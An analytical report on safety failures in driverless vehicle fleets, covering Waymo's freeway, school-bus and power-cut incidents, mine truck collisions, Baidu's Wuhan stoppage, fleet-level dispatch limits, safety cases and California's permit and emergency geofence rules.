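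The entries resumed in the autumn. Waymo recorded eight between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November, Waymo made a change to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing for recall 26E086, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Wilkins calls this a software update, but the wording suggests a narrower change meant to keep cars away from closures. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones.

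The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. It had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Recall 26E086 covers all 4,488 driverless cars, and the freeway halt is its interim remedy.

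The timing of the entries suggests that many had shared causes. Eight entries in 37 days is about one every four or five days. If they occurred independently at that rate, a day with three or more would come only about once every 700 days. Yet Waymo had five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports, citing California's Department of Motor Vehicles, that three cars entered construction zones in Burlingame on separate occasions. When several cars make the same mistake in one small city, a missing closure or confusingly placed cones are a more likely cause than chance.

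Once one car has entered a closed lane, a dispatcher can route the others around that lane, even if nobody yet knows why the first car entered. But the dispatcher has to receive a report of the entry within minutes. Waymo has not published how soon the next car arrived after each first entry, or whether its software tried to divert that car.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the eleven autumn entries, but eleven cases are too few to show that such entries rarely cause crashes. Even if each entry had a 24% chance of causing a crash, eleven in a row would pass without one about one time in 20. Without the number of freeway trips, nobody outside the company can calculate how often a trip led to an entry, or whether the June remedy lowered that rate. The remedy may have prevented many entries, though not all.

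### Stopped school buses

Waymo's school-bus recall involved a fault in the driving that no limit on routes contained. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In late 2025, some Waymo cars stopped as required but then set off again while the lights were still flashing.

Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A long-standing feature keeps its cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Each feature made sense separately, but together they led some cars to conclude wrongly that they were blocking the school bus and to move to let it pass.

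The first known case was on 22 September 2025. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo sent out an update to correct it between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour, the last on 14 November, when the update was still reaching the fleet. No collisions had occurred.

A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the inquiry covers nearly 3,000 cars, and most of the violations under examination happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. These later violations may have a different cause, so Waymo could have fixed the fault it found in October 2025 and still have cars that pass stopped buses.

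A dispatcher could reduce the danger by keeping cars off bus routes before and after school. The timetable is available well in advance, so this limit is easier to apply than one for floods. However, school buses stop on residential streets all over a city, so the limit could shut the fleet out of whole neighbourhoods for several hours a day. It would also not cover a bus running late or on a diversion.

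Waymo issued another recall in November 2026 after a car followed the directions of a police officer controlling traffic by hand, lost sight of the officer behind an obstruction, and was then in a collision. The officer gave the instruction only by gesture at the junction, so no timetable could have included it, and the driving system had to retain and follow it. A dispatcher would have had no information about it unless someone had reported that police were controlling the junction.

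### The argument over quick fixes

The strongest public criticism of Waymo's handling of these faults is Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, written after the June recall. Koopman argues that with floods, school buses and construction zones, Waymo made a quick fix, kept operating, and then had more incidents. He concludes that temporary restrictions on where cars go are hard to get right because nobody can track every hazard in real time. He also thinks Waymo should have stopped to investigate after the first Phoenix entry, on 11 April. The next five came eight days later, and Waymo has not published what it did in between.

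Koopman's argument fits the floods and the construction zones in Phoenix, where Waymo restricted its cars and the problem returned. It fits the school buses less well, since the quick fix there was a change to the driving software. The autumn freeway entries are a further complication because they came after Waymo had completed a software remedy that it had months to work on. Careful repairs therefore seem to have had some of the same problems as hurried restrictions.

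Koopman asks why anyone should believe that the next quick fix will work, and his question applies to both the flood and the construction-zone restrictions. An operator could answer by testing a restriction on past events before relying on it. For floods, it could find out when each road flooded during several years of storms and check whether the restriction would have taken effect beforehand. If water regularly arrives before the official alerts in Atlanta, such a test would probably have revealed it without putting a car on the road. For construction zones, the operator could compare its closure list with where crews placed their cones. Waymo may have run tests like these, but its filings contain no results.

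In Waymo's defence, a partial restriction can be much better than nothing while engineers work on a fix. The public learns about the cars that entered the water but not about those the restriction kept away. If the April rules diverted 100 cars from flooded roads and missed one, they were worth having. The company could settle much of this argument by publishing how many trips its restrictions changed and how many of those would have met a real flood or closure.

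Unlike the conditional restrictions, suspending service or freeway trips doesn't depend on a closure list or weather feed, so stale data can't make it fail. The lost trips are easy to see, and an operator will want to lift the suspension as soon as possible, so the evidence that justifies lifting it matters as much as the decision to impose it.

### Driverless trucks in mines

Mines show more clearly than Waymo's filings what happens when a central system directs driverless vehicles, because the link between a central instruction and a truck's movement is more direct. For years, control rooms in Western Australia have sent driverless haul trucks along roads drawn in a digital map. The control system gives each truck its route, while people drive water carts and other vehicles on some of the same roads. The software in the cases below was not a language model, and the roads were closed to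 the public.

Significant Incident Report No. 226, from the state's mines regulator, describes a collision between a driverless haul truck and a water cart. The control system had sent the truck along a turn that was in its map but not marked on the ground. The truck was therefore following a valid route, but the water cart's driver had no visible sign that a road branched off there.

At the mine, the data had changed before the road did, the reverse of the problem in Atlanta. A runtime check that compared the truck's route with the map would have approved the turn even if the map was up to date, because the map already showed the turn.

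The system lacked a limit on when map changes take effect. For example, the software could keep a new turn unavailable until someone on site confirms that its markings are in place. Robotaxi operators need a similar rule when they add a pickup point or reopen a street. If the map shows a street as open an hour before workers remove their barriers, the dispatcher can send cars there without breaking any limit it has been given.

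At BHP's Jimblebar mine in 2019, driverless trucks slid into each other after rain. Slower driving is the usual precaution on wet haul roads, but the trucks' speeds had not come down. The reduction needed is easy to underestimate. Braking distance is proportional to the square of speed and inversely proportional to the road's grip. If a truck travelling at 50 km/h needs 25 metres to brake on a dry road, it needs 50 metres when rain halves the grip. To stop within 25 metres again, it has to slow to about 35 km/h.

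The problem at Jimblebar was a missing command, which a runtime check on outgoing commands can't catch. A separate program could have monitored the rainfall and lowered all speeds, but it would have needed a rule for how wet a road must be before slowing vehicles, and a way to tell when the road was dry enough to speed up again.

The collision at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine, also in 2019, followed a reported loss of wireless coverage. Fortescue did not count it as a failure of its autonomous system. Wireless coverage helps keep trucks apart when a control room directs them, so this classification is weak evidence of whether the operation as a whole was safe. It may still be a fair description of the truck's software, which can only act on the messages it receives.

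The choice of boundary also affects the safety record. If an operator of 200 robotaxis excluded every incident that began with a lost signal, its dispatcher might appear to have had no incidents all year. A more useful record would include these incidents, list lost coverage as the cause, and describe what each vehicle was doing when contact dropped. A truck that continues under its last order needs a different fix from one that stops in another truck's path.

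### What triggers a limit

The table compares the cases by the limit involved, the information that should have triggered it, and what went wrong. Several entries are uncertain because the operators have not published how they chose and checked routes.

| Case | Limit | Trigger | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio flood, April 2026 | Any earlier flood restrictions are undisclosed | Water detected by the car | The vehicle, which slowed but did not stop |
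| Atlanta flood, May 2026 | Stay away from higher-speed roads that may flood | Weather monitoring, including official alerts | The data, which came too late; perhaps also the limit, which may have been too narrow |
| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | Stay out of closed construction zones | Planned closures and ramp signs | The vehicle, which missed the signs; possibly the closure data as well |
| Bay Area lanes, May 2026 | Stay out of closed lanes | Cones on the road | The vehicle; a limit on whole roads would not have covered one lane |
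| Freeway lanes, 9 November 2026 | Reduced exposure to closed lanes | Undisclosed | The limit did not keep cars away, for unknown reasons |
| School buses, 2025 | No known limit on routes | The bus's lights and stop arm | The vehicle, which set off too early |
| Mine truck, report 226 | Keep to roads in the control system | The control system's map | The data, which included a turn not marked on the ground |
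| Jimblebar, 2019 | Drive more slowly on wet roads | Rain | The limit, because speeds stayed the same |
| Christmas Creek, 2019 | Undisclosed | Wireless contact | Disputed; the company did not count a system failure |

An operator can often choose between several triggers for the same hazard. Suppose the 200-car fleet sends a car along a low road every four minutes. Heavy rain starts at 6:00 one evening, and the road floods at 6:20, just as a car arrives. The weather service issues an alert at 6:35, and it reaches the dispatcher at 6:38. By then, five cars have driven into the water.

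None of the five trips broke limit (c), because no flood alert was in force when they started. The alert arrived within the three minutes that the fleet allows. Two of the fleet's safety indicators, the number of late alerts and the number of cars on closed roads, would therefore show nothing wrong. The operator would learn about the problem only by also counting cars that met floodwater, whether or not there was an alert.

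A report from the first car would trigger a road closure sooner. If that car detects the water at 6:20 and the dispatcher closes the road a minute later, the other four cars never enter it. The San Antonio car detected the water before driving on, so it could in principle have warned other cars. The car that Knudsen rode in entered one flooded road at normal speed, so it may not have detected any water to report. A car that loses its wireless connection can't send a report.

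The operator could instead close the road whenever the forecast includes heavy rain. Cars would then avoid the water, but many would take unnecessary detours. Suppose heavy rain is forecast on 60 evenings a year and the low roads flood on 10 of them. If each closure lasts four hours and affects 5% of the fleet's 400 trips an hour, it diverts 80 trips an evening. The 50 evenings without a flood would cause 4,000 unnecessary detours a year, out of about 3.5 million trips.

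That is roughly one trip in 900, which seems a small disruption for keeping cars out of floodwater. However, the detours would all happen on wet evenings, when more people want a ride and other roads are busier. A forecast also wouldn't warn of flooding from a burst water main, so the fleet would still depend on the first car to reach the water or on a report from someone in the street.

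## Incident reports: whole fleets stopping at once

A whole fleet can also fail at once when something every car relies on stops working. Engineers call this a common-cause failure: one event disables several things that their designers expected to fail independently. The cars in a driverless fleet usually run the same software, use the same mobile networks and get help from the same pool of people.

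A per-car average can hide this risk. Suppose each car in the invented 200-car fleet independently gets stuck in one hour out of 1,000. Usually no car is stuck, occasionally one or two are, and 100 at once is too unlikely to plan for. Now suppose the cars also share a wireless network that fails in one hour out of 10,000 and stops them all. The average car is then stuck for 1.1 hours in 1,000 instead of 1, an increase the operator might not notice, but the whole fleet stops at once about every 14 months.

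Clearing the cars away also gets harder, because recovery crews are another shared resource. Ten crews that each take half an hour to clear a car would need five hours to clear 100.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) described the effect on its fleet in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks remote assistance staff to confirm that it can cross, and waits for an answer.

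The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and the cars handled the outage for several hours. At around 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and answers slowed, so some cars remained stopped at junctions where the signals were out. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the company logged as needing outside help. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve it. Waymo notes that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, seems to have counted stops rather than cars when it wrote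 that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. City staff kept these records to run their services, not to measure the effect of robotaxis, and the agency believes many incidents went unrecorded.

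Some of the times the city reported don't fit Waymo's account very well. The first fire crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car in the way at about 2:20 pm, long before the surge in requests. Most of the city's reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service. This later peak is easier to explain, because a suspension only prevents new trips. Cars already out still had to find somewhere to park or cross more dark junctions to reach a depot. Waymo told them to pull over, then brought them back in waves.

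The power cut also affected Waymo's fallbacks. Some of its facilities lost power, so it had begun returning cars to the depot at about 3 pm. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks failed too, though Waymo doesn't mention this in its explanation of the delays.

A Waymo manager told a city hearing in March 2026 that the company did not cancel trips straight away because its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations, The Voice of San Francisco reported. The electricity company's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic. Koopman, the safety researcher who criticised Waymo's quick fixes, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's timeline largely supports him. The cars waited for answers as their designers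 intended, but the company kept sending them on trips for almost an hour after the answers had slowed down.

### How the backlog grows

Waymo has not published how many requests it received or how long each one took, so this example uses invented numbers to illustrate how such a backlog develops. Suppose a fleet of 500 cars has 30 helpers who take three minutes per request. Each helper can clear 20 requests an hour, so together they can clear 600.

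On an ordinary evening, the cars send 300 requests an hour and the helpers are idle half the time, so they could handle 600. If the requests are independent, chance moves the hourly total up or down by only about 17, so the staffing looks generous. Then the power fails, and each car sends four requests an hour. The total rises to 2,000 an hour, and the queue grows by 1,400 an hour. A car that joined the queue after an hour would wait two hours and 20 minutes.

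A real queue would not get that long, because a waiting car sends no further requests. In this example, the queue stops growing when 350 cars are waiting and 150 are moving, because 150 moving cars send 600 requests an hour, which is as many as the helpers can handle. Each car then waits 35 minutes for an answer, and 70% of the fleet is standing still, much of it at junctions.

A fallback has to work in the conditions where the normal system fails. Asking a person no longer does at this point, because the same power cut that makes the cars need help also uses up the available helpers. The operator could still rely on its helpers for one confused car on a normal night, but it couldn't use its records of those nights to predict what happens in a blackout.

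Hiring enough people for the worst evening would be expensive. The fleet would need 100 helpers to keep up with 2,000 requests an hour, and about 85 of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary evening. At the hearing, city supervisor Bilal Mahmood called for a workforce that can expand in an emergency. That would help in a blackout that lasts all night, but extra staff would have to start very quickly to prevent the queue from forming, since about 300 cars in the example are waiting after half an hour.

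Waymo had roughly 70 helpers on duty worldwide two months later, which suggests that it had little room for a surge. At three minutes per request, 829 cars could overload all of them if each car asked for help about every 35 minutes, even with no requests from other cities. A simple confirmation probably takes less time. At 30 seconds per request, each car would have to ask about every six minutes to overload the helpers, which is still plausible in a district where most of the lights are out.

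Waymo's main change lets staff mark a region as blacked out. With this context, the cars send fewer confirmation requests at dark signals. If such a marker cut requests by three-quarters in the 500-car example, the 30 helpers could keep up. Waymo has also set up an alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

However, many cars share the marker. If someone marks the wrong area or forgets to remove the marker, every car there may become less cautious at the same time. Waymo has not said who can set the marker or what checks apply to it.

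### Waiting or going ahead

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early deployment, when the fleet was smaller. A car that waits for confirmation at a dark junction avoids the risk of misjudging another driver and causing a crash, but it may block a bus or an ambulance.

Which risk is greater depends on how many crashes the confirmations prevent. If unconfirmed crossings led to a crash once in 100,000 times, and asking a person halved that rate, confirming 7,000 crossings in an evening would prevent about 0.035 crashes. That is about one crash every 29 such evenings, and ambulances might be delayed on each one. If unconfirmed crossings instead led to a crash once in 1,000 times, halving the rate would prevent three or four crashes in a single evening, which might justify long delays.

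Waymo could narrow this range by publishing how often its helpers told a car not to cross. If the helpers almost always agreed with the car, the confirmation requests added little except delay. If they often refused, that would be a strong argument for keeping the requests and having fewer cars on the road during a power cut.

If an answer will take 35 minutes, the car may also be able to turn into a side street or park instead of crossing or blocking the junction. To do this, it needs to receive the expected waiting time before it arrives, because a car that has already stopped at the front of a queue of traffic may have nowhere else to go.

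### When the person makes the mistake

A remote helper can answer promptly and still be wrong. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote helper. Markey's doubts that cars reject bad advice stem from this incident.

At least two Tesla robotaxis have crashed while remote staff were driving them. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) gives the details from Tesla's reports to the federal regulator. In July 2025, a car would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for help. The remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another monitor asked for help with navigation, and the operator drove the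 car into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph. Both crashes happened in Austin with no passengers on board, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

A third operator hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph in Houston in May 2026 while getting a car out of a dead-end street. There may have been more such crashes since. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the blogger Motorhead (2026) counts five interventions by remote operators in later crash data.

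Tesla's crash reports can't show how often remote interventions fail, because an intervention that goes well doesn't produce a report. That is why every intervention in them ended in a collision, a point Electrek stresses. Three crashes would be alarming if there had been 30 interventions, but might be acceptable at these speeds if there had been 30,000. Neither Tesla nor the other six companies that Senator Markey asked publishes the total, so nobody outside them can calculate how reliable human help is.

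The crashes show that taking over a vehicle remotely can be unsafe even at low speed. All three happened below Tesla's 10 mph limit for remote driving. The limit presumably makes crashes less severe, but it doesn't prevent them.

Remote driving would also make a backlog worse, because the operator has to stay with one car until that car is clear. If each rescue took 10 minutes, the 30 helpers in the example would handle 180 cars an hour instead of 600. Waymo has a tool that can move a stuck car forward at 2 mph, but the company told Senator Markey that staff had never used it outside training.

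### The Wuhan stoppage

Helpers can't assist cars that can't reach them, which may be what happened in Wuhan. The city's police began receiving reports of stopped cars at about 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, according to Zhang's *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (2026). The cars were from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, and some had stopped on elevated highways. A traffic police officer said the problem had affected at least 100 cars, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic.

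Police reported no injuries, though videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars. One passenger spent nearly two hours on a journey that normally takes 20 minutes (Wang, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, 2026). His car had stopped on an elevated ring road and left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded. Another passenger's emergency-button calls were repeatedly cut off, and he had to ring customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered (凤凰网, *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营*, 2026).

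The police's preliminary finding was a "system failure", a term too broad to identify the cause. Two days after the stoppage, a city transport official said the authorities would publish the results of their investigation, but the government had not published a cause by late July. By early September, Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had fixed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

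The most common unofficial explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's central servers. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that this was more likely than a failure of the driving software, and an automated message in one car cited a "network issue". *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, states as fact that the lost connection triggered a safe stop, but it names no source. The stops almost certainly had a shared cause, since 100 cars would not develop separate faults on the same evening. But a faulty software update or bad commands from a server could have looked much the same to passengers.

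If the cars did lose contact, the fallback failed more seriously in Wuhan than in San Francisco, because Waymo's cars could usually continue once an answer arrived, whereas Baidu's could not have requested help. Analysts quoted by TechNode (2026) suggested that the designers of the safe stop may not have considered the effect of many cars using it at once. Police can manage one car that stops in its lane after losing its connection, but 100 cars stopped on a city's main roads can block the routes that recovery crews need. A draft Chinese standard would require cars to deal with a lost connection by themselves.

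China apparently suspended new permits for driverless cars after the stoppage, although the government never announced this. Bloomberg reported the suspension in late April, citing unnamed sources, in a story The Straits Times carried as *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Under the suspension, companies could not add cars to their fleets or expand to new cities. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*.

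Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026) supports the claim that regulators had tightened control, but reports that Baidu's competitors Pony.ai and WeRide had added hundreds of cars during the year, for which they may already have had permits. In July, Bloomberg's sources said regulators were gradually issuing permits again after an industry-wide safety review (The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026)). A pause of about three months therefore seems likely, but it may have been less strict than the first report suggested. Apollo Go returned to some outer districts of Wuhan in August.

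### Limits for the whole fleet

Some of the stopped Waymo cars in San Francisco were blocking other Waymo cars. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that staff may need to free certain cars before others, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

If five robotaxis are waiting in a line at a dark junction for confirmation, helpers who answer requests in the order they arrive may reach the third car first, but it can't move until the two in front have gone. Answering the front car first lets the whole line advance. On a city block, the cars may form a loop in which each one blocks the next, and helpers then have to find a car that can back out or turn off. They can see such patterns only on a map of the whole fleet. Smith suspected that poor handling of the queue had made the delays worse, and Waymo has since said that it has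 a triage system for prioritising problems.

A dispatcher can help before the line forms. Limits (a), (b) and (c) of the 200-car fleet each concern one car and its trip, so a program can check a command against them without knowing where the other 199 cars are. A fleet-level limit applies to a total across the fleet. The table gives examples with invented numbers. It assumes six helpers, who can answer 120 requests an hour, and five recovery crews, who can each clear two cars an hour.

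| Limit | Reason for the number |
|---|---|
| No more than 25 cars in one district | If the district loses power and each car sends four requests an hour, the helpers receive 100 an hour and can keep up |
| No new trips into a district while the fleet has 10 open requests | Ten requests take the helpers about five minutes to clear |
| No more than 10 cars on elevated roads without a hard shoulder | If all of them stop, the crews can clear them in an hour |
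| No more than 10 cars receive new software on its first day | A faulty release can strand only 10 cars |

The cap of 25 cars per district has to apply on ordinary evenings too, because a power cut comes without warning. Passengers would wait longer after a concert or a football match, when the operator most wants to send more cars. The cap also fails if several districts lose power together, since the cars in three full districts would send 300 requests an hour to helpers who can answer 120. The cap on open requests covers that case because it applies whatever the cause of the requests and wherever they come from.

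In the earlier example of 500 cars, the helpers can support only 150 moving cars during a blackout, whatever the dispatcher does. Without a fleet-level limit, the other 350 stop wherever they need an answer. A limit lets the dispatcher tell most of them to park while they still can. The fleet carries about the same number of passengers either way, but with the limit, more of the stopped cars are at the kerb instead of in junctions.

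The command has to go out early. A limit of 50 open requests would take effect in the 500-car fleet after little more than two minutes. Waymo's new alert is a step toward this, but people still have to decide how to respond. An automatic limit would avoid that delay, but it would sometimes stop trips because of a brief burst of harmless questions. No operator has published a test of either approach.

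A limit on open requests would have done little in Wuhan if the cars had lost contact with the dispatcher, because it would have received no requests and could not have told the cars to park. Only limits already in force when the connection fails, such as the cap on elevated roads, still work. What each car does next depends on its own instructions for losing contact. For instance, it could continue to the next place where it can leave the traffic lane.

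A company's fleet-level limits also apply only to its own cars. SFMTA expects several more companies to run driverless cars in San Francisco. If four companies each kept to a limit of 25 cars in a district, a power cut could still stop 100 cars there without any dispatcher exceeding its limit.

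## Independent review: safety cases, permits and emergency orders

No single kind of evidence can show that a dispatcher stays within its limits. A proof covers the logic of a runtime check but not the data it reads, and a clean operating record covers only the conditions the fleet has encountered. Someone has to combine the evidence, and people outside the company then have to judge the result.

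### How a safety case fits the evidence together

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), published by the University of York, sets out a method for building a safety case, which combines the evidence that a system is safe into a single argument.

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "no car runs flat away from a depot". The writer divides the claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the smaller claims back to the original one. It usually relies on assumptions, for example that no more than one depot closes in any hour.

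A good safety case also includes "defeaters", the engineering term for specific reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. For instance, if all the data on battery use comes from summer trips, the claim about flat batteries may not hold in January. The operator can collect winter data, narrow the claim to warm weather or record the doubt as unresolved.

Hawkins and colleagues mark the points in an argument where readers need a separate reason for confidence, such as the list of hazards. The main argument shows that the operator has dealt with every hazard on the list, and a second argument has to show that the list is good enough. They also divide the top claim into two parts, that the system is safe in the conditions it was designed for and that it remains safe outside them. For a dispatcher, the second part would include losing its closure feed.

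### A sketch for closed areas

Suppose the operator of the 200-car fleet claims that its dispatcher never starts a trip into a closed area. The claim depends on four smaller ones:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The operator's definition of "closed" covers every closure that matters | Hazard analysis, incident reports | The analysts considered every way a road can close | A police officer waves traffic away from a street that is open on the map |
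| 2. The closure list matches the roads | Comparison with work crews' records, counts of cars that met a closure | Crews record their times accurately | A water main bursts and nobody reports it for 20 minutes |
| 3. The runtime check rejects every trip through a listed closure | Proof, simulated trips with deliberately faulty commands | The program in use is the one that engineers proved | Someone changed the code after the proof |
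| 4. No trip avoids the check, and cars keep to the approved route | Review of software permissions, comparison of approved routes with routes driven | The logs are complete | A car chooses a new route on the way |

If all four claims are true, the main claim follows. The proof strongly supports the third, but further proof would not help with the second.

The fleet makes about 3.5 million trips a year, and closures affect one in 100, or 35,000. If the closure list is out of date for one in 1,000 of those, the dispatcher will start 35 trips a year into closed areas even with a perfect check, so it is wrong to say that this never happens.

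The operator could claim instead that the dispatcher never starts a trip into an area that has been on the list for at least five minutes. The evidence can support this, but the 35 trips still happen. The operator has to mention them in the safety case and explain why they are tolerable, perhaps because the cars recognise barriers and turn back. That explanation would need strong, separate evidence, since Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past cones into closed freeway lanes.

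### What the standards cover

ISO 26262 is the main international standard for hazards caused by faults in a road vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers grade each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the harm could occur, and how easily people could avoid it. A higher grade requires more rigorous development and testing.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation, such as a camera that works poorly in low sun. It also covers foreseeable misuse.

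Both standards apply to systems installed in vehicles, so neither covers a dispatcher running on a company's servers. The distinction between them is still useful. A road-closure feed that crashes has a fault, while one that works as designed but omits police closures has the kind of weakness that ISO 21448 addresses.

UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product, including the infrastructure, maintenance and operations that its safety depends on. It lists many topics that the developer must address or give a reason for leaving out, but it doesn't prescribe a design or a pass mark. It also requires an independent assessment. The standard can cover a dispatcher if the operator defines the product broadly enough to include it.

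York's method, SACE, has eight stages, from defining where a system will operate to verifying that it meets its safety requirements. Hawkins and colleagues limit it to the development of an individual autonomous system, so it does not cover safety management once the system is in service or problems that arise when several autonomous systems work together. An operator could treat the dispatcher as the individual system, but would need more than SACE to deal with ten cars competing for six depot bays.

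UL 4600 is therefore the best fit of the four for a service that includes dispatch, but none of them provides a ready-made argument for a dispatcher.

### Uber's guidelines for its partners

Uber dispatches driverless cars that belong to other companies, and it has its own process for deciding which companies can join. Uber (2025) describes three phases: planning, demonstration and operation.

In the first phase, the partner writes a five-part safety plan. It describes the proposed service, the partner's approach to safety, its compliance with laws and standards, how it will respond to incidents, and the safety figures it will report each month, including collisions, traffic citations and complaints. Uber's safety team discusses the plan with the partner, visits for a demonstration and recommends whether to admit the partner.

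Uber encourages partners to write a full safety case but does not require one. It may examine particular claims in the case. It judges whether a submission is credible but does not verify the assumptions and evidence behind it. It sets no single standard or pass mark for all partners. Each partner remains responsible for deciding whether its vehicles are safe enough for public roads.

Uber justifies this division by saying that partners know their own operations best. That is reasonable for brakes and sensors. But when Uber chooses the trips, it knows which closure data its software used, and the partner may not. Uber would then need to provide evidence for the second and fourth claims in the sketch.

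The guidelines extend beyond the car, and their examples of what developers have tested include fleet-management systems and depot tools. But they are written for Uber's partners, so they cover the evidence that partners give Uber. A complete safety case for the Austin service would also need the evidence that Uber should give its partners, which the guidelines don't cover.

### California's permits

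California's rules for driverless cars changed on 28 April 2026. A company that wants to run a commercial service must describe its safety case to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) under the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. Its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* lists 14 elements that the description must include, such as remote operations, incident response and cybersecurity.

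The company must also complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. At five miles a trip, the driverless miles amount to 10,000 trips. Even if none of those trips broke a safety limit, the true violation rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. The 200-car fleet makes 9,600 trips a day, so that rate would mean nearly three violations a day. The safety case must therefore provide most of the assurance that dispatch is safe.

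The rules hardly mention dispatch. The safety case must show that the *driving system* poses no unreasonable risk, and both the rules and SAE International's standard exclude dispatch from the driving task. The rules count dispatching as "remote operations support" only when a person does it. None of the 14 elements is specifically about dispatch software, though a company could discuss it under operational safety.

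A company needs an amended permit before it makes any of seven changes, such as expanding to a new area or raising the cars' top speed by more than 15 mph. The seven do not include replacing the dispatch software or doubling the size of the fleet.

The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says companies need only describe how their evidence supports the safety case, because the full evidence may be very long and technical and no single safety standard covers automated driving systems. The department can consult outside experts when it reviews a case, but it doesn't have to.

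Some companies objected that California's idea of a safety case was broader than UL 4600's, according to Covington lawyers writing on Inside Global Tech. The DMV rejected the objection. The lawyers also note that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk", which leaves the DMV considerable discretion.

### Two minutes to direct a fleet

Since 1 July 2026, California's emergency officials have been able to send driverless-car companies an emergency geofence, an order for a fleet to leave and avoid a marked area. The rule sets a two-minute deadline, but accounts differ on what has to happen within it.

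The regulation requires a company to instruct its cars "to leave or avoid an identified area within two minutes" of getting the message. On a quick reading, that could mean either that the cars have two minutes to leave or that the company has two minutes to tell them. *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, an article in the trade magazine CCJ, reported that companies must ensure their fleets exit the area within two minutes.

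The state law behind the regulation makes clear that the two-minute deadline applies to the company's instruction. In the text reproduced by FindLaw, the sentence begins "Within two minutes of receiving an emergency geofencing message" and then requires the company to issue the direction. Neither the law nor the regulation sets a deadline for the cars to leave the area.

The regulation's history supports this reading. A draft by the California DMV (2025) defined the marked area as one where driverless cars could not operate until the agency that sent the message allowed them back. Commenters complained that this definition went further than the law, and the department changed it to match the law.

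California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the press release announcing the final rules, is stricter than the definition. According to the release, cars already inside the restricted area "must exit", no more may enter, and a company whose cars violate the restriction may lose some or all of its permission to operate. The release gives the two-minute limit only for directing the fleet, so sending an instruction on time may not be enough.

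In two minutes, a car at 25 mph covers about 0.8 miles, so it could enter a small area and leave by the other side before the company has told it anything.

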